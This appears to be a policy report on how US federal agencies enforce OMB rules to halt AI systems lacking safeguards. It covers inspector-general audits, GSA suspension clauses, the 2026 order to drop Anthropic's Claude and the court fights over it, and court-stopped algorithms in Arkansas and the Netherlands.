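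The list that the SBA finally posted in March 2026 contained seven AI uses. MeriTalk reported that officials told GAO these were in early development and "not close to full implementation." If so, none of the seven needed safeguards yet, whatever its risk label. GAO recommended that the SBA write reporting procedures, define responsibilities, and record key decisions, and the SBA agreed. The recommendations did not require the SBA to stop using any system, and GAO's findings concerned disclosure, not the safety of a particular system.

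In September the SBA's inspector general reported on an AI pilot, missing from the public list, for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The pilot appears to be part of the agency's work with Palantir. The SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the company in January for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", FedScoop reports, and announced in July that it was expanding the work to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud.

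The inspector general believes the pilot is high-impact. SBA managers told the auditors that it isn't, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, at least if investigators can't read every loan file. In that case, a flag largely determines whom they investigate, and a fraud investigation significantly affects a borrower even if it never leads to charges. The managers would have a stronger case if the model only sorted loans that investigators were going to examine anyway.

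This does not prove that the SBA broke the shutdown rule. The pilot may qualify for Vought's exemption, although the published accounts don't mention the certificate it would need from the Chief AI Officer. It is also uncertain how many borrowers the model had affected by September.

The inspector general made six recommendations, none of which was to pause the pilot:

- finish the charter of the AI governance board, which had not yet met, and bring officials together to manage the work
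- complete and publish an AI strategy and compliance plans
- create a process for updating policies on technology, data, privacy and cybersecurity
- adopt a generative AI policy with safeguards
- collect all AI uses across the agency and update the inventory at least once a year
- develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses

The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close each one after seeing evidence that the agency has carried it out. Douglas Robertson, the agency's deputy chief information officer, acknowledged in his reply that the SBA had not completed every OMB requirement.

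The argument about the pilot could continue despite agreement on the last item, because the SBA could write a careful process, apply it to the fraud model, and again conclude that the model isn't high-impact. But it would have to write down its reasons, which would give the inspector general something more specific to challenge.

The audits also give reason to put less weight on the SBA's report that it had no high-impact uses. The agency had not put in place a process for identifying them, so it had not searched systematically. The National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reported none, and the SBA's example is little reason to doubt them. Still, it matters whether an agency looked, as NASA said it had before ruling out three of its uses. A report of zero is much easier to believe, and easier to correct if it is wrong, when the agency names the uses it considered.

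In May the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report every year on its use of AI. The SBA neglected an existing disclosure duty for four years, but an agency may find it harder to ignore a committee that oversees it than a general reporting requirement.

### Homeland Security and Agriculture

The inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported on the department's AI governance in February 2025, the same month OMB told agencies it had paused its first memorandum. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a Chief AI Officer, reviewing its components' AI uses, and setting up working groups. The inspector general also identified 20 areas where DHS needed to improve and warned that weak governance raised the risk of harm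 to people's safety and rights.

DHS could act on governance findings like these without shutting down any system. The report is also hard to use as evidence of noncompliance, because DHS says every deployed high-risk system had either met the first deadline or received an extension. The inspector general's findings suggest some caution about that claim, since DHS judged its own compliance while its governance still had gaps.

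The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that officials had put adopting AI ahead of security controls. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that the department did not fully meet cybersecurity and governance requirements for its critical AI systems, which left it open to attacks and data loss. The department apparently went ahead with AI before finishing its controls, which a shutdown rule is supposed to prevent.

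Security controls overlap only partly with OMB's safeguards, though, so a secure system could still lack an appeal process. Agriculture's rules also require each information system to have an Authorization to Operate. If an AI system lacks that approval, security officials have a separate reason to take it offline, whether or not anyone has labeled it high-impact. It is unclear whether the department paused any of its critical systems after the audit.

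### Which agencies auditors choose, and how late they report

The IRS, SBA, DHS and Agriculture are a small and unrepresentative group. Veterans Affairs has nearly half of the government's high-impact uses, and a hospital tool cleared by the Food and Drug Administration may have much better records than a model for selecting tax returns. The four missing files at the IRS are therefore a poor guide to the files at Veterans Affairs hospitals.

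Auditors also look where they expect problems. TIGTA (2025), in its October report on the IRS's main management challenges, noted that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for staff cuts and improve tax collection. Because of those cuts, TIGTA planned to review how the IRS performed in the 2026 filing season. Choosing targets this way should make auditors more likely to find failures than if they picked agencies at random. But TIGTA had been examining AI at the IRS since at least 2024, and an agency that expects auditors has more reason to keep good records, so an agency that nobody audits might do worse.

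Audits also describe conditions that may have changed by the time they are published. TIGTA's June 2026 report on chat services relied on conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the SBA had already announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir when its inspector general published the advisory on the fraud pilot. The IRS has also been moving quickly. Three days after TIGTA's September audit became public, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the agency's chief wanted to rely more on AI. The IRS had cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its headcount had barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 new hires.

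## Stopping a system already in use: contracts, staff and orders from outside

Most of the AI that federal agencies use every day involves a contractor, so an agency that wants to stop a system has to deal with a company as well as its own staff. It also needs people who can do the work without the system. Both problems make it harder for the agency to enforce the shutdown rule against itself and can help it justify a waiver.

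The broadest documented order to stop using AI in the federal government came from the president and was unrelated to safeguards. On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump told every agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Defense Department allowed up to 180 days to remove them. In September the General Services Administration (GSA) was offering Claude to other agencies at a discount.

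### What the contracts allow

Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72 percent of the deployed uses in the 2025 inventory, counting only entries that include how the agency developed the system. More than half of all entries lack this information. Among projects not yet deployed, contractors and in-house teams were about even. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own AI, or that they can build a prototype but need a company to run it at full scale. If the second explanation is right, agencies will keep depending on vendors for the systems that the shutdown rule covers.

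GAO studied 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department, Homeland Security (DHS), Veterans Affairs and GSA, and published the results ten days after the April deadline. The purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements. GAO selected them deliberately, and they are too few to represent the whole government. Most were for services, in which the vendor keeps the software running and supplies results continuously. An agency can stop using a service fairly easily, but what it keeps afterwards depends on the contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, bought a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images but did not secure the right to share the results with its state and federal partners.

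A contract can also prevent an agency from fixing a system. FEMA needed a second tool quickly, one that helps communities write plans for reducing disaster risks, so it used an existing contract that did not let it require further testing from the vendor. If a high-impact system bought on such terms lacked required testing, the agency would have to test it without the vendor, negotiate a change to the contract or turn the system off. Officials who run part of Maven, the military's targeting software, told GAO that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They have since added performance requirements.

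OMB tried to prevent such problems in a separate memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, issued the same day as Vought's rules on using it. Contracts must include terms on issues such as privacy and dependence on a single vendor. Agencies should also decide early whether a system is likely to be high-impact and tell bidders what documentation they must supply. But the memorandum helps little with systems that agencies bought earlier.

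Vendors sometimes add AI that an agency did not request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. A maintenance chatbot is unlikely to be high-impact, but a vendor could also add an AI feature to hospital or benefits software. The agency would then have to notice the feature, classify it and find out whether it can be switched off separately.

Three of the 13 systems have been retired, and GAO gives a reason for only one. In January 2023, before OMB's shutdown rule, VA dropped a program that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The program had never gone into production. DHS told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used either of its two tools. The date is close to the April deadline, but this is weak evidence of enforcement because there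 is no stated reason or risk label.

VA officials recorded no lessons from the program they dropped, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required its staff to keep such records. GAO's finding suggests that agencies' purchasing files may be no better than the inventories at showing why a use ended. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons.

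### A new right to suspend

In October 2026 GSA adopted a contract clause that gives the government an explicit right to suspend use of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Will (2026) quotes the central sentence in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." GSA's June draft had allowed a suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem. The final wording doesn't require an agency to show that the vendor did anything wrong.

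Standard federal terms for commercial products already let the government end a contract for cause or for its own convenience, so agencies rarely need the general termination right that the clause leaves out. The clause covers who pays to remove the AI after a termination for cause, and it caps the vendor's share at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the vendor would owe at most $500,000.

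That cap probably won't matter when an agency stops a system under OMB's rule. If the agency failed to write an impact assessment, the vendor has not breached the contract, and the agency would presumably bear the whole cost. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

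*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause therefore does not cover much of the AI that worries people most, including face matching and statistical risk scores. It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting vendor terms, so a company could not use its standard license to block a suspension.

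The clause could also help with monitoring. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that substantially weakens a model's safety guardrails or performance, and the government can run its own automated tests. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final terms a significant improvement on the drafts, but warns that a requirement to prioritize "objectivity" leaves some room for officials to put political pressure on a vendor.

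An agency with a suspension clause can no longer blame its contract for keeping a noncompliant chatbot on. But the clause only permits suspension, so officials still have to want to turn the chatbot off.

### Staff who could take over the work

Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies. Those who had successfully expanded pilot projects stressed that a supportive supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. An official who wants to turn off a working system because a document is missing probably needs similar backing, and is less likely to get it while the White House is pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

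Agencies also have few specialists to complete the safeguards. They posted 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but Brookings counts only 160 listings for full-time roles requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Many recent hires were on probation when the administration cut the workforce, which made them easier to dismiss, but nobody knows how many left. The shortage also affects purchasing. VA officials told GAO that a lack of technical experts had made it hard to decide how to compare vendors for a system that helps assess benefits claims.

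In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI agents for computer work such as network monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*), not about letting AI decide who gets food assistance. He would give such agents minimal privileges and let them run alone only with good risk management and continuous monitoring, which is a defensible way to run security software. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favor of keeping humans involved.

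His point about resources applies more widely, though. Human oversight is one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and an agency with too few people to review a system's decisions probably also has too few to make those decisions without the system.

### How dependence can justify a waiver

One of the two grounds for a waiver, "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", is hard to apply to a late impact assessment but much easier to apply to human oversight.

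Suppose a benefits office with 60 examiners starts using a program that recommends decisions, and 40 of the examiners leave over the next two years. The program is high-impact, so someone has to oversee it, but the remaining 20 can check only a fraction of its recommendations. Making them check enough to catch serious errors would delay payments by months. The Chief AI Officer could plausibly call that delay an unacceptable impediment and waive the oversight requirement. The same argument would have failed two years earlier, when the office had enough examiners to check the recommendations.

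An agency can thus create the conditions for its own waiver, because Vought's wording does not exclude impediments that the agency caused. No agency is known to have made this argument for a waiver. One that did could be acting in good faith, since people waiting for disability payments would suffer if the program were shut off. A waiver would also be better than leaving the program running without telling anyone.

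Slow purchasing gives agencies more reason to keep a system running. VA leaders told GAO that awarding a conventional contract can take two years, so an agency that stops using a vendor's system may wait a long time to replace it.

Agencies can reduce their dependence on a system before a deadline. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies access to models from several companies, so a user who loses one can switch to another. An office could also keep enough trained examiners to process urgent claims by hand. But spare staff cost money every year, and an agency under pressure to cut jobs will find them hard to justify.

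### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company's terms prohibited what the courts describe as lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept that wording, and it refused on 26 February.

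| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department's Chief Information Officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic |
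| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to pause Hegseth's determination |
| 27 August | The California court sets aside a separate designation made under a different law |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the 3 March determination by two votes to one |

In a social media post, Trump ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months for agencies using the products "at various levels". News reports differed on who had the six months. PBS described the phase-out as applying to the Pentagon, while DW said it also applied to "other agencies". An agency that used Claude in an office tool could reasonably have been unsure whether it had to stop immediately or had until late August.

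The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the post also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out. The threat suggests the government expected to need the company's help to stop using its products.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its software may support. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and underlying model. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which left Michael unsure whether the company might make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor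 as Palantir. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the company's refusal was endangering critical military operations.

Anthropic argued that it had openly set two limits on its product, and denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'" to disable it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demand. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. It told the court that the department had wrongly given it no advance notice, and that the government was punishing it for its public advocacy on AI safety.

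The courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and described Anthropic's supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

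The appeals court was reviewing a determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company with "noble intentions" can still pose a supply chain risk if it can change the product so that it stops doing what the department needs. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

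The majority also responded to the point about the kill switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the department can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber". The same problem applies to any agency that buys a frequently updated model, whatever one thinks of the dispute. The vendor can change how the system works after the agency has tested it, but an agency that refuses updates ends up with an old model.

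### What was removed, and the war with Iran

MeriTalk reported at the time that civilian agencies began removing Anthropic's technology from their systems soon after Trump's post. It is unclear how much they removed. The stop also didn't last everywhere. In September, GSA extended its offer of Claude to agencies at $1 per user until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The California rulings presumably made the extension possible. The offer doesn't prove that any particular agency resumed using Claude, but it is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban still in effect.

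At the Defense Department, the 180 days ended on 2 September. It is uncertain whether the department met that deadline, and it has no public inventory to check. Hegseth's determination, which also bars contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, still stands after the September ruling, although Anthropic could appeal further.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's post, so the phase-out overlapped with a war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, which Palantir supplies, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Next Web reported in June that Maven was running Claude at the time. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions.

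If those reports are right, the military was relying on Claude in combat just after the president ordered the government to stop using it. The phase-out allowed this, and cutting off targeting software on the first day of a war could have been dangerous. But it shows that operational need can largely determine how quickly an agency stops using a system, even when the president wants it stopped and the department has called the product a security risk.

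Outsiders, including the vendor, may not be able to tell what a system is doing during such a period. One US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in it. Newsweek cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. When a model runs inside another company's product, its maker may be unable to confirm whether the customer used it on a given day or has stopped using it.

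### Why this was not enforcement of the safeguard rule

The order to remove Claude applied to everything its developer sold, so an agency had to stop using Claude to summarize meeting notes even if it could use a competitor's model for the same task. Under OMB's rule, an agency that had to stop using Claude for benefits claims could still use it for meeting notes. The order was not based on any agency's failure to test Claude, write an impact assessment or arrange for appeals.

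OMB's rule also requires an agency to stop using a system only until it adds the missing safeguard. Trump said the government would not do business with Anthropic again, so no agency could have avoided his order by completing its paperwork. OMB's rule almost certainly doesn't cover Maven anyway.

The appeals court's reasoning shows why banning a vendor is simpler than reviewing each use of its product. Hegseth could have examined each contractor's use of Claude and stopped only the risky uses, but the court accepted his choice of "a clean break" over the delay and expense of doing so. OMB asks agencies for roughly the case-by-case review that Hegseth avoided. That review is less likely to stop harmless uses, but it gives officials many more chances to decide that a particular system can stay.

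The department also had an alternative supplier, OpenAI, which reached an agreement with it as Anthropic was losing its place as a supplier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. An agency that gets its hospital software from a single company would not have that option.

### Two systems that courts stopped

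Courts have halted government algorithms over failings closer to a missing safeguard. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people could receive under Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Some people lost many hours of care a week. In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

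The state then tried to keep using the algorithm through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too. In 2019 Arkansas adopted a new contractor-run assessment and standard times for care tasks such as bathing and dressing. The court case ended the use of the old algorithm but did not restore the nurses' earlier freedom to decide.

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined work, tax, benefits and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighborhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

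No single system replaced SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets certain partnerships of public bodies, some of which include private organizations, pool and analyze data on organized crime and other problems. The law permits some of the data sharing that had made SyRI controversial, and critics had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The nickname exaggerates the connection, because the law has other purposes and names the partnerships it covers.

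### Speed, completeness and reversal

| Stop | Who ordered it | Time allowed | How complete it was | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's rule | The agency running the system | One year to add safeguards, then none | No proven case | An agency may restart a system once it complies |
| Anthropic, civilian agencies | The president | None for some, six months for others | Unclear | GSA was offering Claude in September |
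| Anthropic, Defense Department | The defense secretary | 180 days | Unclear | An appeals court upheld the determination |
| Arkansas algorithm | A state judge | None | The state first tried to continue under an emergency rule | A new assessment in 2019 |
| SyRI | A Dutch court | None | The system ended | A different data-sharing law in 2024 |

The court orders took effect quickly, but by then the Arkansas algorithm had affected people for more than two years. OMB's rule should be able to stop a system sooner, because agencies are supposed to find missing safeguards themselves, before anyone is harmed. But the Internal Revenue Service set a date for its missing assessments only in response to an audit.

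The orders from outside also left better evidence. For Arkansas and SyRI, a public ruling names the system and gives the reason for stopping it. The Anthropic orders are public too, though they don't show what each agency removed. An agency that stops its own system under OMB's rule doesn't have to publish anything comparable, so some shutdowns may be missing from the public record.

The main weakness of OMB's rule is that the official who would order a stop works for the agency that wants the system. None of the stops ordered from outside had to overcome this. The Arkansas judge did not need the algorithm to get through a backlog of cases. Hegseth led the department that used Claude, but he wanted it removed, and he still allowed up to six months to do it.

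The people in Arkansas could sue because state law required public notice, and the Dutch plaintiffs could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. OMB's memorandum gives people affected by a federal system no such basis for a lawsuit.
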